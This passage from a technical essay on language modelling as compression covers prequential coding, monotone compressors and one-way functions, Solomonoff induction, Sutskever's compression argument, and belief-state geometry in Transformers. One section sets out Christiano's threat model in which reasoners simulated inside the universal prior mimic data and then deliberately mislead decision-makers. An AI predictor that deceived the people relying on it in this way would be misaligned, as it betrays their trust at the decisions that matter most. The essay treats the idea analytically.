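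If the size of the decompression program isn't counted, a program that contains the whole of enwik9 could "compress" it to a single bit that means "print the file". The memorisation that Valmeekam and colleagues suspected in their Wikipedia test would be a milder form of the same cheat. When the model's weights are counted, memorising a text saves nothing, because the information removed from the compressed file has to be stored in the weights.

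Whether a large model saves more space than it takes up depends on how much data it has to compress. Chinchilla saves 14.7 percentage points over LZMA2 on text, so it would need to compress nearly a terabyte of similar text to make up for its own 140 gigabytes. It was impractical for Delétang and colleagues to test this, so they trained small models on Wikipedia instead. For each amount of test data, bigger models did better up to a certain size, beyond which the extra parameters took up more space than they saved. The best size grew with the amount of data. Ordinary scaling laws do not include this limit because loss does not count the size of the model.

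The limit is less tight than it looks for the largest models, though. Chinchilla's training corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens amounts to several terabytes of text, so the 140 gigabytes its parameters take up is small by comparison. Two bytes per parameter is also a crude measure of how much a model has learned, since it gives the same figure for a network of random numbers as for a trained one.

### Offline compression and online code length

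All the rates in the table's first three columns are for offline compression, meaning that a laboratory trained the model beforehand on other data and the compressed size leaves out the weights. Published losses are also offline figures, as are the scores of *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), which ranks language models by how well they compress text and explicitly excludes the storage needed for the weights.

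The alternative is online code length, also called prequential coding. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained model. The sender encodes the first item with it, the receiver decodes the item, and both train their copies on it in exactly the same way. They use the updated model for the second item, and so on. The sender doesn't need to send the weights, because the receiver learns them from the decoded data. A model that learns slowly gives a longer code, because it predicts the early items badly and those items take many bits.

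In the two-letter language, suppose the receiver does not know that A has probability 0.8, and both parties estimate it with Laplace's rule, which adds one to the number of As and to the number of Bs so far and takes the proportions. A gets 1/2 before any letters arrive and 2/3 after one A, and B gets 1/4 after two As. The string AAB therefore takes $-\log_2(\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac14) = 3.58$ bits, compared with 2.97 for the model that had the right probabilities from the start. The extra 0.62 bits come from having to learn the probability. Over a thousand letters containing 800 As, Laplace's rule uses about 727 bits and the model with the right probabilities 722, so learning one number takes about five extra bits in total. A network with billions of adjustable numbers has far more to learn.

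*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) measured how many bits it takes to send labels using an image classifier, including any bits spent sending the classifier itself. In one test, the receiver has 60,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and needs the label for each. Without a model, the labels take 199,000 bits. Sending a trained network's weights in the usual format takes more than 8.6 million bits, 45 times as many. With online coding, the labels took 4,100 bits, 2% of the original, and the resulting network classified 99.5% of new digits correctly. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, online coding took 27% of the original bits, while sending the weights took over 2,500 times the original. The networks' many parameters therefore did not prevent compression, provided the receiver could rebuild them.

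The difference between the online code length and the finished model's loss on the same data can be interpreted as the amount of information the trained weights contain about the data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the same quantity as the area between the loss curve during learning and its final level. Two models can reach the same final loss but differ greatly in this area if one needed much more data to get there.

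Large networks can predict poorly at first. On CIFAR10, one of Blier and Ollivier's networks predicted labels better than chance after 1,000 images, but it took 5,000 before its total code length fell below that of sending the labels with no model. The method is also slow because the receiver has to repeat all of the training, which is why Delétang and colleagues did not try it with Chinchilla.

Programmers have built online compressors for text, however. According to *Nacrith* (2026), a paper on compression software, the program NNCP trains a Transformer while compressing and uses about 1.19 bits per byte on the first 100 million bytes of the Wikipedia file. Zhang and colleagues report an offline rate of 10.2% for Llama 3.2 1B on that text, or about 0.82 bits per byte. The comparison doesn't establish that Llama is the better learner, because NNCP starts untrained and learns only from that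 file, whereas Llama had already been trained on a vast amount of other text.

### Compressors that preserve order

In practice, language models can be turned into excellent compressors, but the reverse conversion produces poor language models, even though the slogan "language modeling is compression" suggests that both directions work equally well. Mazor, Morgan and Pass looked for a mathematical reason in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (October 2026) and published a theorem characterizing exactly which compressors correspond to predictors.

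The answer is those that preserve order, which they call monotone. If one text comes before another alphabetically, its compressed version must also come before the other's. Arithmetic coding has this property. In the two-letter language, ABA follows AAB in the dictionary, and its codeword, 1011, follows 1001. The theorem concerns efficient programs, meaning those whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the text, and it has two halves:

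- From an efficient predictor whose total excess loss is $\delta$ bits, one can build an efficient order-preserving compressor whose average output is at most $\delta + 2$ bits above the entropy.
- From an efficient order-preserving compressor whose average output is $\delta$ bits above the entropy, one can build an efficient predictor with a total excess loss of at most $\delta$.

These are totals for a whole text, so the gap of two bits does not grow with its length. Arithmetic coding proves the first half. The proof of the second half starts by feeding random binary digits to the decompressor. If a text has a codeword of 10 digits, a string of coin flips will begin with that codeword one time in 1,024, and the decompressor will output that text. In general, a text with a codeword of $\ell$ digits comes out with probability at least $2^{-\ell}$, so this random process, used as a model of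 the source, has a loss of at most $\ell$ bits on that text.

Its next-token probabilities can be computed quickly if the compressor preserves dictionary order. The probability of "gate" after "she locked the" is the share of random strings that decode to texts beginning "she locked the gate", divided by the share that decode to texts beginning "she locked the". If codewords have up to 1,000 binary digits, there are $2^{1000}$ random strings, far too many to check. But texts with the same beginning are next to each other in dictionary order, so in an order-preserving compressor the strings that produce them form one unbroken block. A program can find each end of the block by repeated halving, in about 1,000 steps, and the length of the block gives the share. If the compressor scrambles the order, the relevant strings could lie anywhere, and there is no obvious quick way to count them.

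Delétang and colleagues' method needs no order, but it introduces a small error at every token. Mazor and colleagues illustrate the error with a source that emits 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. Codewords have whole numbers of digits, so the ratio between the two probabilities that the method assigns is always a power of two. The closest probabilities it can assign are 2/3 and 1/3, which waste about 0.014 bits per symbol. The waste reaches 14 bits after a thousand symbols and keeps growing, whereas the new construction's error is fixed for the whole text.

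### What one-way functions have to do with it

Mazor and colleagues show that the condition about order is necessary if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, meaning that an efficient program given a typical output has at most a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. Multiplying two large primes is the standard candidate. Most of modern cryptography assumes that one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would also show that P does not equal NP.

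If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom generators, which are programs that expand a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient program can tell from a truly random one. Suppose a source picks a random seed of 1,000 bits, uses a generator to expand it into 2,000 bits, and outputs those 2,000 bits followed by the seed. The output is 3,000 bits long, but its entropy is only 1,000 bits because the seed determines the rest.

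A compressor for this source can store only the last 1,000 digits and restore the rest by running the generator on them. No compressor can do better on average. A predictor reads from left to right, so the generator's output comes first. Those digits look random to an efficient program, so an efficient predictor loses about one bit on each, nearly 2,000 bits in total, before it reaches the seed. Its excess loss is about 1,000 bits, and this excess grows in proportion to the seed's length. If the source wrote the seed first, the predictor could avoid this excess, because after reading the seed it could compute everything that follows.

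The proof that no efficient predictor can do appreciably better than a bit per digit on the generator's output is by contradiction. Suppose one did. On truly random digits it could do so only rarely, because the probabilities it assigns to all possible strings must add up to one. Anyone could then use its loss on a string to tell, with some reliability, whether the string came from the generator. By definition, no efficient program can do that.

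Mazor and colleagues also prove a converse, using a 1989 result by Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby. If one-way functions do not exist, even in a slightly weaker sense, then every efficient compressor for a source that a program can efficiently sample yields an efficient predictor that is almost as good, whether or not the compressor preserves order. The claim that prediction and compression are the same thing is therefore false in its full form if one-way functions exist, which is unproved but accepted by most experts.

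In the counterexample, as in Yudkowsky's list of primes, the part that makes the text simple comes last. Passages like this, such as encrypted messages, make up only a tiny part of ordinary writing. In *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, a survey of the formal links between the two fields, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) note that their hardest results concern very broad classes of problems, and that more restricted learning tasks are more likely to have efficient solutions. We can therefore infer little from the theorem about how well a model can do on novels and web pages. The theorem also doesn't fully explain why gzip generates text so badly, since, as Mazor and colleagues concede, today's language models also have far more computing power than ordinary compressors. It does show that a text can have a short, easy-to-use description that is unavailable to anything that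 has to predict the text in order.

### What the equivalence adds to the sufficiency argument

Training a model to lower its loss on text also trains it to compress text, because a text can be compressed to within two bits of the model's total loss on it in bits. Compression therefore adds no evidence to the argument that predicting text well enough is sufficient for general intelligence. Sutskever's claim that compressing the statistics of text requires capturing what produced them restates his claim about prediction, so it gives no new reason to anyone who doubted the claim about prediction.

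The mathematician Gregory Chaitin's maxim "comprehension is compression", which Blier and Ollivier quote, goes beyond the equivalence between prediction and compression. Arithmetic coding can use any predictor, from a table of letter frequencies to Chinchilla, so the equivalence doesn't show that a compressor understands what it compresses. Gzip finds real regularities in Wikipedia, but people don't generally say it comprehends the text. Huang and colleagues found that better compressors tend to score higher on benchmarks, but this is an empirical result from testing models and doesn't follow from the equivalence.

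Final loss measures how well a model predicts after training, but not how large the model is or how much data it needed. Proponents of the sufficiency argument usually state it in terms of final loss alone. Someone who thinks intelligence involves finding short explanations or learning quickly will also want to count model size and training data.

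## Universal induction, the ideal predictor

Online code length is greater for a learner that learns slowly, but it also depends on which learner the sender and receiver start with. In the 1960s the mathematicians Ray Solomonoff and Andrei Kolmogorov removed most of that dependence by considering every possible computer program as an explanation of the data. Solomonoff turned this idea into a method of prediction called universal induction. No computer can carry it out, but mathematicians have proved a limit on its total error.

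### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, \ell(p) : U(p) = x \,\}$$

Here $U$ is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of the program $p$.

A program that means "print 01 half a million times" produces a string of a million alternating binary digits (010101...), and it takes no more than a few hundred bits even in a clumsy programming language. The shortest program for a million coin tosses almost certainly contains the whole string plus an instruction to print it, which makes it slightly longer than a million bits. There are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ strings of a million bits but fewer than $2^{999{,}990}$ programs shorter than 999,990 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have a program that saves more than ten bits.

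Li's lecture slides from Tsinghua University, *Understanding the Behaviors of LLMs*, compare the digits of pi with a repeating string and a random-looking one. A short program can print the digits of pi, yet they look random to anyone who only counts how often each digit or group of digits occurs. *My (Mis)adventures with Algorithmic Machine Learning* points out that statistical compression methods can't take advantage of such a program. Kolmogorov complexity takes into account any regularity that a program can express, whether or not it shows up in the statistics.

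### Solomonoff's prior

Solomonoff's starting question, as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) puts it, was how likely a universal computer is to produce a particular output if someone feeds it random programs. If a coin toss decides each bit of the program, a particular program of 10 bits turns up with probability $2^{-10}$, and one of 20 bits with probability $2^{-20}$. The probability that the output begins with $x$ is then

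$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $x*$ means any output that starts with $x$. This is the Solomonoff prior, or universal prior. Many programs may produce the same beginning, and all of them count, but each extra bit of length halves a program's weight.

To predict the next digit, universal induction compares the weight of the programs that continue with 0 to the weight of those that continue with 1. Suppose, for simplicity, that the string so far is 010101 and only two programs produce it. One is 10 bits long and alternates forever. The other is 15 bits long and prints 010101 and then only ones. The first has 32 times the weight of the second, so the probability that the next digit is 0 is 32/33, or about 97%. If it is 0, the second program is ruled out.

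For coin tosses, the important program is a short one that copies the rest of its input to its output. Each digit takes one more bit of input whether it is a 0 or a 1, so both continuations get the same weight and the prediction stays close to 1/2. Universal induction covers random sources as well as fixed patterns, because a short program can turn coin tosses into any random process whose probabilities a computer can calculate.

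### A limit on total error

Call the odds that govern a source its law, $m$, and let $K(m)$ be the length of the shortest program that turns coin tosses into sequences with those odds. For binary digits, write $m_t$ for the true probability that digit $t$ is a 1, given everything before it, and $M_t$ for the universal predictor's probability. Then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\big[(M_t - m_t)^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(m)$$

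(The version in Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, has $K(m)\ln 2$ on the right, because it adds up the errors on every symbol. With two symbols the errors are equal, so counting one of them halves the total.)

The proof has two steps. First, a fraction $2^{-K(m)}$ of all random inputs begins with the shortest program for $m$, and that program uses the remaining coin tosses as its random input. So $M(x)$ is at least $2^{-K(m)}$ times the true probability of $x$, for every string $x$. Taking logarithms shows that the universal predictor's total loss can exceed that of the true law by at most $K(m)$ bits, however long the string gets. Second, by Pinsker's inequality, the squared error of each prediction is at most $(\ln 2)/2$ times its expected excess loss in bits. Summing over all predictions gives the theorem.

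Suppose the law takes a million bits (125 kilobytes) to write down. The universal predictor's total expected squared error is then at most about 347,000, even over an unlimited sequence. A forecaster who was off by 0.1 on every digit would add 0.01 to the total each time and exceed that limit after about 35 million digits. Because the universal predictor's total never exceeds the limit, however long the sequence runs, its errors must shrink towards zero.

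There is an even simpler version when the source has no randomness. Grau-Moya and colleagues imagine a program that generates an endless stream, such as a simulation of a fluid. If the program's shortest form is $N$ bits long, universal induction predicts the stream perfectly after fewer than $N$ mistakes. The predictor bets on the option with more weight, so each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The true program holds at least $2^{-N}$ of the weight and never loses any of it, so the total can halve at most about $N$ times.

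Universal induction is the clearest known case in which predicting well requires finding the law of the source. The predictor starts with no knowledge of the subject, yet its probabilities provably approach the true ones. This result assumes that a computable law produced the data and that the predictor has unlimited time, and it counts only errors on sequences the source actually produces. It also doesn't identify a single correct program, because programs that never disagree on the data all keep their weight.

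### Incomputable, and relative to a machine

No program can compute $K(x)$ for every $x$. If one could, a second program could use it to search all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The second program would be far shorter than a million bits, but no program that short can print such a string. The universal prior is incomputable for a related reason. Some programs run forever without printing anything, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that will eventually print something. Running more programs for longer raises an estimate of $M(x)$ towards the true value, but there is no general way to tell how far below it the estimate remains.

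Complexity also depends on the choice of universal computer. Any such machine can run programs written for another using a translator, so switching machines changes $K$ by at most the translator's length. A translator of 10,000 bits adds no more than about 3,500 to the limit on total error, which hardly matters over an endless sequence but matters a great deal for a string of six digits. The theorem holds even for a universal machine designed to print *Hamlet* in response to a one-bit command.

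The most serious limit is the amount of data the bound requires. A predictor that always answers 1/2 has a squared error of at most 0.25 per digit. For a law of a million bits, the universal bound guarantees a lower total error only after about 1.4 million digits. Nobody knows $K(m)$ for human writing, but a law that produced it by way of detailed people in a detailed world would have to specify an enormous number of particular facts. Its description could well be longer than the several terabytes of text that Chinchilla was trained on, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing about a corpus of that size. Universal induction could still predict the corpus well long before it had enough data to identify the exact law, because it also competes with every simpler, approximate law.

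### Sutskever's lecture at the Simons Institute

In 2023 Sutskever lectured at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley on what universal compression implies for neural networks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*, he chose an idea from 2016 because he could not talk about OpenAI's current work.

He asked why unsupervised learning, which is training on data without labels or instructions, helps with tasks at all. Supervised learning, in which each example comes with the right answer, has a mathematical guarantee that a model with enough examples for its size that does well on them will also do well on new examples of the same kind. Pretraining has no such guarantee, because the developer lowers the loss on raw text but cares about something else, such as success at answering questions.

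Sutskever asked the audience to imagine two files, $X$ and $Y$, and a very good compressor that compresses them together. It will use patterns in $X$ to shorten $Y$. Let $X$ be a large heap of unlabelled text and $Y$ the data for the task that the developer cares about. If $X$ alone takes 10 million bits, $Y$ alone takes 1 million and the two together take 10.4 million, then they share 0.6 million bits of structure, and $X$ has made more than half of $Y$ redundant. The standard theorem behind this, as the blog post *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning* sets it out in its reconstruction of the lecture, is

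$$K(X,Y) = K(X) + K(Y \mid X) + O(\log K(X,Y))$$

where $K(Y \mid X)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $Y$ when it can consult $X$. Apart from the small last term, the shortest program for both files together contains the best possible use of $X$ for $Y$. This matters because a network cannot consult its whole training corpus each time it makes a prediction, but it can train on everything at once.

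The ideal compressor in this argument is the shortest program that outputs the data. Sutskever argued that no real compressor can beat it by more than the length of that compressor's own code, because a program can include the compressor. He applied this to practice by treating a neural network as a small computer and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts its weights, as a search over the programs it can run. Larger networks therefore come closer to the ideal. Sutskever acknowledged that the unlabelled data might still be useless for the task, but a near-ideal compressor would guarantee that no other method could have got much more out of it.

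He also conceded that none of this is needed to explain GPT's behaviour, since a model that has learned the distribution of internet documents will continue their patterns. For independent evidence he turned to iGPT, a Transformer that OpenAI trained in 2020 to predict the next pixel of an image. As its pixel predictions improved, so did a simple classifier that used the network's internal activity to identify what was in the picture. iGPT reached 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and on the harder ImageNet it came close to the best unsupervised methods of the time without matching them. This supports the claim that prediction yields reusable features, though we would also expect this result from ordinary explanations of why networks learn features.

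### Objections to the analogy

An online question about the talk, *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?*, reports an audience member's objection that the order of the data matters when training a network but not for Kolmogorov complexity. The objection is right about actual networks, since a network that trains on one file and then another can lose some of what it learned from the first. The shortest program for $X$ followed by $Y$, however, is almost exactly as long as the one for $Y$ followed by $X$.

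A bigger difficulty is that the shortest program may be impossible to find. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* calculates that the expected time to find a solution by guessing programs at random doubles with every bit of the solution's length. At a billion guesses a second, finding a solution of only 100 bits would take about 40 trillion years. The paper also argues that learning can shorten the search by giving short names to pieces of code that have been useful before. This is one reason pretraining looks valuable, and Kolmogorov complexity doesn't capture it because it ignores running time.

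Gradient descent is much faster than guessing, but it doesn't search every possible solution. Shaw et al., in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, proved that training objectives with the ideal guarantees exist for Transformers, at least in the limit of infinite data. They built one that computers can optimise and tested it on an algorithmic task. The objective favoured a simple solution that generalised well, but standard optimisers starting from random weights failed to find it.

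In the Tsinghua slides, Jian Li accepts as a hypothesis that language models roughly approximate Solomonoff's predictor, but notes that the theory ignores the size of the model, functions that a Transformer can't represent, and simple programs that no efficient learner can find, such as one-way functions. He also rejects the idea that compression is the same as general intelligence. In his view, compression covers what a system infers from the data it has, but doesn't explain what drives it to explore and collect new data.

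Good compression also does not show that a network is doing anything like universal induction. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a low loss is compatible with Solomonoff-style prediction but does not establish it, because any decent predictor exploits visible regularities. That seems correct, and it weakens the inference that a network is approaching the ideal because its loss is falling. To show that a network is doing something like universal induction, researchers need data generated by programs they know.

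### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind created such cases. They generated random programs in a tiny language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the outputs, which were at most 256 symbols long. They reasoned that these outputs are samples from a cut-down version of the universal prior, so a network with enough capacity that reached the lowest possible loss on them would reproduce that prior's predictions. Raising the limits on length and running time would bring those predictions closer to the full prior's.

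Most random programs are uninteresting, so Grau-Moya and colleagues also proved that a developer can sample some programs more often than others without losing universality, as long as every program keeps some chance of being sampled. Their own adjustment to the sampling produced 137 times as many interesting programs.

Larger networks predicted the outputs better. All of the networks beat a baseline calculated from the length of a shortened version of the program that generated each sequence, although Grau-Moya and colleagues call that baseline loose. The networks did worse on sequences from longer programs, as the theory would suggest. In tests on fifteen algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, training on random programs gave the Transformers a small gain in accuracy.

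A separate test used a simpler family of random sources for which researchers can compute the best possible predictor exactly. After training on those sources, the largest Transformer matched that predictor almost perfectly. But it failed badly on sequences four times longer than those it had trained on, while an older type of network, the LSTM, got worse more gradually. The exact method still works on longer sequences, so the Transformer had learned to give the right answers up to a certain length without learning the rule.

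Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to language models in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*. They argue that human text, code and mathematics amount to a heavily biased but approximately universal sample of program outputs, and that the models trained on it may be among the most practical approximations to universal induction so far. Their review also includes evidence that language models do not match the theory closely. A predictor that updates as the theory requires should not, on average, change its forecasts after reading continuations it has generated itself, but researchers found that leading language models systematically do. Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory only describes a model at the optimum of its training, which defends the theory but limits how much it explains about existing models.

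Another line of work turns short descriptions into guarantees for real networks. Suppose a trained classifier can be described in $k$ bits and makes few errors on $n$ independent training examples. In the simplest version, with 99% confidence, its true error rate exceeds the training error rate by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{k \ln 2 + \ln 100}{2n}}$$

With a million bits and a hundred million examples, the gap is at most six percentage points. With seven billion parameters at 16 bits each, the formula gives nearly 2,000 percentage points, which guarantees nothing. *A Tutorial on Algorithmic Information Theory in Modern ML* (Ujvary, Reuter and Sun, 2025) describes how Lotfi and colleagues obtained meaningful guarantees of this type for language models with billions of parameters by compressing them. These guarantees cover new text from the same source as the training data, but not unfamiliar tasks.

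### Nearly ideal predictors

The theorem about total error concerns the ideal predictor, and a network will at best be close to it. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, asked how much of the guarantee survives. Let $\eta$ be the network's total excess loss, in bits, compared with the ideal predictor on sequences drawn from the universal prior. Averaged over all sources, weighted by that prior, the additional squared error is at most of order $\eta$. For one particular source with law $m$, the additional error can be as large as the order of

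$$\eta \cdot 2^{K(m)}$$

and Li and Teng proved that this worst case occurs for infinitely many sources. (They used AI tools to draft the proofs, which they then checked.)

For example, suppose a predictor is perfect except that, after an opening that occurs in about one in a million sequences, it predicts 1/2 for each of the next 10,000 digits. Each of these predictions adds at most one bit of loss, but only in one sequence in a million, so the total expected excess loss is under 0.01 bits. If a source always starts with this opening and continues in a fixed pattern, the predictor is off by about 0.5 on all 10,000 digits, though its average loss over all sequences barely reflects this.

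For a law of a million bits, the factor $2^{K(m)}$ makes the worst-case guarantee worthless. Real networks need not fail in the worst possible way, and Li and Teng think the gap between the two results helps explain why language models do so well on average. They also show how a developer can protect an important but rare family of tasks. If the family makes up a share $\lambda$ of the training data, the additional error on it is of order $\eta/\lambda$, apart from a small logarithmic term. Raising that share from one in a million to one in a hundred cuts the main term ten-thousandfold, which is a reason to choose the training data deliberately rather than wait for a lower average loss. Li and Teng also show that the choice of universal computer matters much more for approximate predictors than for the ideal one. A translator of $c$ bits can multiply an approximate predictor's error term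 by up to $4^c$, whereas it only adds a constant for the ideal predictor.

### Reasoners inside the prior

In 2016 Paul Christiano raised a stranger worry about the ideal predictor itself. The universal prior gives some weight to every program, including short programs that simulate whole universes with simple physical laws. Intelligent beings may evolve in some of these universes. They might work out that their universe is simulated by one of the programs in the prior, and that people elsewhere use the prior to make important decisions. If they wanted to influence those people, they could make the part of their universe that the program prints match the data the people have seen so far. Once their program had earned a high weight, it could print something false when a false prediction would serve them best.

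Such programs might not have much weight, since the true explanation of the data is also a program. Christiano argues by comparing how many bits each needs. The true explanation has to specify our physics and the place in our universe where the data appear, such as one particular camera, and picking out that camera may take many bits. The other program has to specify only its own physics and a simple place from which to print. The beings inside it work out the rest by thinking, and this computation adds no bits because the prior counts only a program's length. They can also concentrate on the data streams that matter to someone's decisions, while the true explanation needs all the bits required to point to its stream.

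The limit on total error still holds if our world follows a computable law, so manipulators can cause only a limited amount of error before their programs lose their weight. But the theorem counts every prediction equally. If an investor relies on a predictor for a million trivial forecasts and one decision about a whole fortune, a small total error is little protection when someone hostile can choose where the error falls.

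A better reply is that the bit count may leave out part of the beings' task. They would have to work out which universal computer the people had chosen, and which of countless possible data streams to imitate. If they spread their efforts over $T$ equally plausible streams, each stream takes about $\log_2 T$ extra bits to specify, which may cancel their advantage in program length. Nobody can calculate the length of either program, so the argument shows that manipulation of the universal prior is possible in principle, but not whether it would dominate.

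The worry also assumes unlimited computation. A program that simulates a universe until a civilisation appears could not finish within the 1,000 steps that Grau-Moya and colleagues allowed, and no trained network is large enough to run it. A prior that penalised long running times would remove most such programs, but it would also remove the accurate simulation of our own universe, leaving rougher models of the world to make the predictions.

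## Must a good predictor model what produced the text?

Universal induction provably ends up close to the true probabilities, but the proof covers only its output. Sutskever's claim is about what a predictor must have captured to produce such output. Physicists who study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems began working out a precise version of this claim about three decades before ChatGPT. Their field, computational mechanics, studies how much of the past a perfect forecaster can forget.

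### Causal states

Imagine a source that emits an endless stream of symbols, and compare two pasts, meaning two streams that it might have emitted so far. If every possible future is exactly as likely after one past as after the other, a forecaster loses nothing by treating them alike. If the odds of some future differ, a forecaster who treats them alike will give the wrong odds. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, sort all pasts into classes on this basis and call the classes causal states. Two pasts $x$ and $x'$ are in the same causal state when

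$$P(\text{future} \mid x) = P(\text{future} \mid x')$$

for futures of every length.

A sufficient statistic is a summary of some data that serves a given purpose as well as the full data would. In the two-letter language of As and Bs, the number of each letter so far is sufficient, which is why Laplace's rule could ignore their order. The causal state is a sufficient statistic for prediction, since someone who knows only the current state can forecast as well as if they remembered the whole past. Shalizi and Crutchfield also proved that, for sources whose statistics stay the same over time, no smaller summary predicts as well, because any summary that predicts equally well must make every distinction that the causal states make. If it makes no others, it is the same set of states under different names.

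The proof relies on the fact that a forecaster's average loss rises when it lumps together pasts that lead to different odds for what comes next. In the two novels that differ by one clue, the clue raises the probability that the gardener did it from 50% to 90%. If there is one other suspect and the two novels are equally common, a forecaster who uses the clue averages 0.73 bits of loss on the culprit's name. A forecaster who lumps the novels together does best by giving the gardener 70% in both, which averages 0.88 bits. The same holds for any distinction that affects what comes next, because mixing two different sets of odds always leaves more uncertainty than the two have on average.

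The premise that the best predictor must track whatever bears on the text is therefore a theorem, if "bears on" means "changes the odds of some future text". *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) describes the causal states and the probabilities of moving between them as an exact solution to finding the smallest optimal predictor.

### A process with three phases

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who starts reading at an arbitrary point doesn't know whether the next digit will be the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random one. The position in the cycle is the hidden state, and the observer starts by giving each possibility a probability of 1/3.

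Suppose the first digit is 0. The fixed-0 phase always produces a 0, the random phase does so half the time, and the fixed-1 phase never does. The weights are 1/3, 1/6 and 0, which become 2/3, 1/3 and 0 after division by their sum. The fixed 0 is always followed by a 1, and the random digit is always followed by a 0, so the observer should predict a 1 with probability 2/3. The table continues the calculation.

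| Digits so far | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is random | Probability of a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row is a belief state, a set of probabilities over the hidden states. With $\eta$ for the current belief and $T^{(x)}$ for a table of the probabilities that each phase emits the digit $x$ and moves to each other phase, the rule for updating is

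$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

After at most three digits, the observer knows the phase. From then on, only the random digit is unpredictable, so the average loss is a third of a bit per digit. A predictor that looked only at the previous digit would always assign probability 2/3 to the opposite digit, and its average loss would be 0.92 bits per digit. A predictor doesn't need to be told that the process has phases, but its loss can't approach a third of a bit unless something in it varies with the phase.

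In three rows of the table, the next digit is a 1 with probability 1/2, but the probabilities for later digits differ. After 01, the digit after next is certain to be 0, while after 10 it is a 1 three times in four. A predictor that merged these two pasts would predict the next digit just as well but the one after it less well. The table also has seven belief states, although the process has only three phases. Shai and colleagues stress that predicting a process can take much more machinery than running it, because the predictor has to work out the hidden state from the output. This agrees with Yudkowsky's argument about predicting people.

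### What the theorem does not require

The theorem determines which past sequences a predictor must distinguish, but not how. People tend to summarise what they understand in a few principles. Queloz and Beckmann argue that this is partly for social reasons, since we need to show others quickly that they can trust us and to pass on what we know. A system trained only for accuracy has neither need, so they expect it to drift towards "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated for people to read.

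A predictor also doesn't need to learn anything that leaves no trace in the stream of text. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many different hidden mechanisms can produce exactly the same stream, so a predictor can't tell them apart however much it reads. If two authors would write the same words in every circumstance, a predictor doesn't need to distinguish them, whatever else differs between them.

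Despite their name, causal states need not reveal causes. According to *Causal blankets* (2020), they are guaranteed to support conclusions about what would happen under different conditions only if the data cover the whole system. Otherwise they are only good for forecasting. A forecaster can use a log of barometer readings and storms to predict rain from a falling needle, but can't tell from the log whether pushing the needle down would bring rain.

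Shalizi and Crutchfield also had to exempt pasts of probability zero. Two perfect predictors can disagree completely about what follows a past that never occurs, because the source never produces data that would settle the disagreement. This matters for general capability because a task unlike anything people have written about is close to being such a past.

Finally, the theorem may not apply to the inside of a Transformer. A recurrent network, an older type, reads one token at a time and carries forward only a memory of fixed size, so it has to keep the causal state in that memory. A Transformer can look back at its whole context for every prediction, so it might work out what it needs afresh each time. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether trained Transformers contain anything like belief states.

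### Belief states in trained Transformers

Shai and colleagues trained small Transformers on streams from processes they had designed, so they could calculate the correct belief after every possible input. They then recorded each network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a stream, and looked for a linear formula that converts activations into beliefs.

Their main test used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. An observer can hold too many different beliefs about its state to fit in a short list like the one in the table. Each belief can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one state, and the correct beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues found the same fractal in a flat slice of the network's 64-dimensional activations. It emerged gradually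 during training and matched more closely as the loss fell. A formula for reading the beliefs from the activations, fitted to 20% of the inputs, also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the pattern vanished, so the formula had not forced the activations into the expected shape.

Another process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many with identical odds for the next symbol. The network represented these states differently, even though predicting the next symbol didn't require it to. Distances between its representations closely followed distances between the correct beliefs ($R^2$ = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and only loosely followed differences in next-symbol odds (0.31). The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the network's layers.

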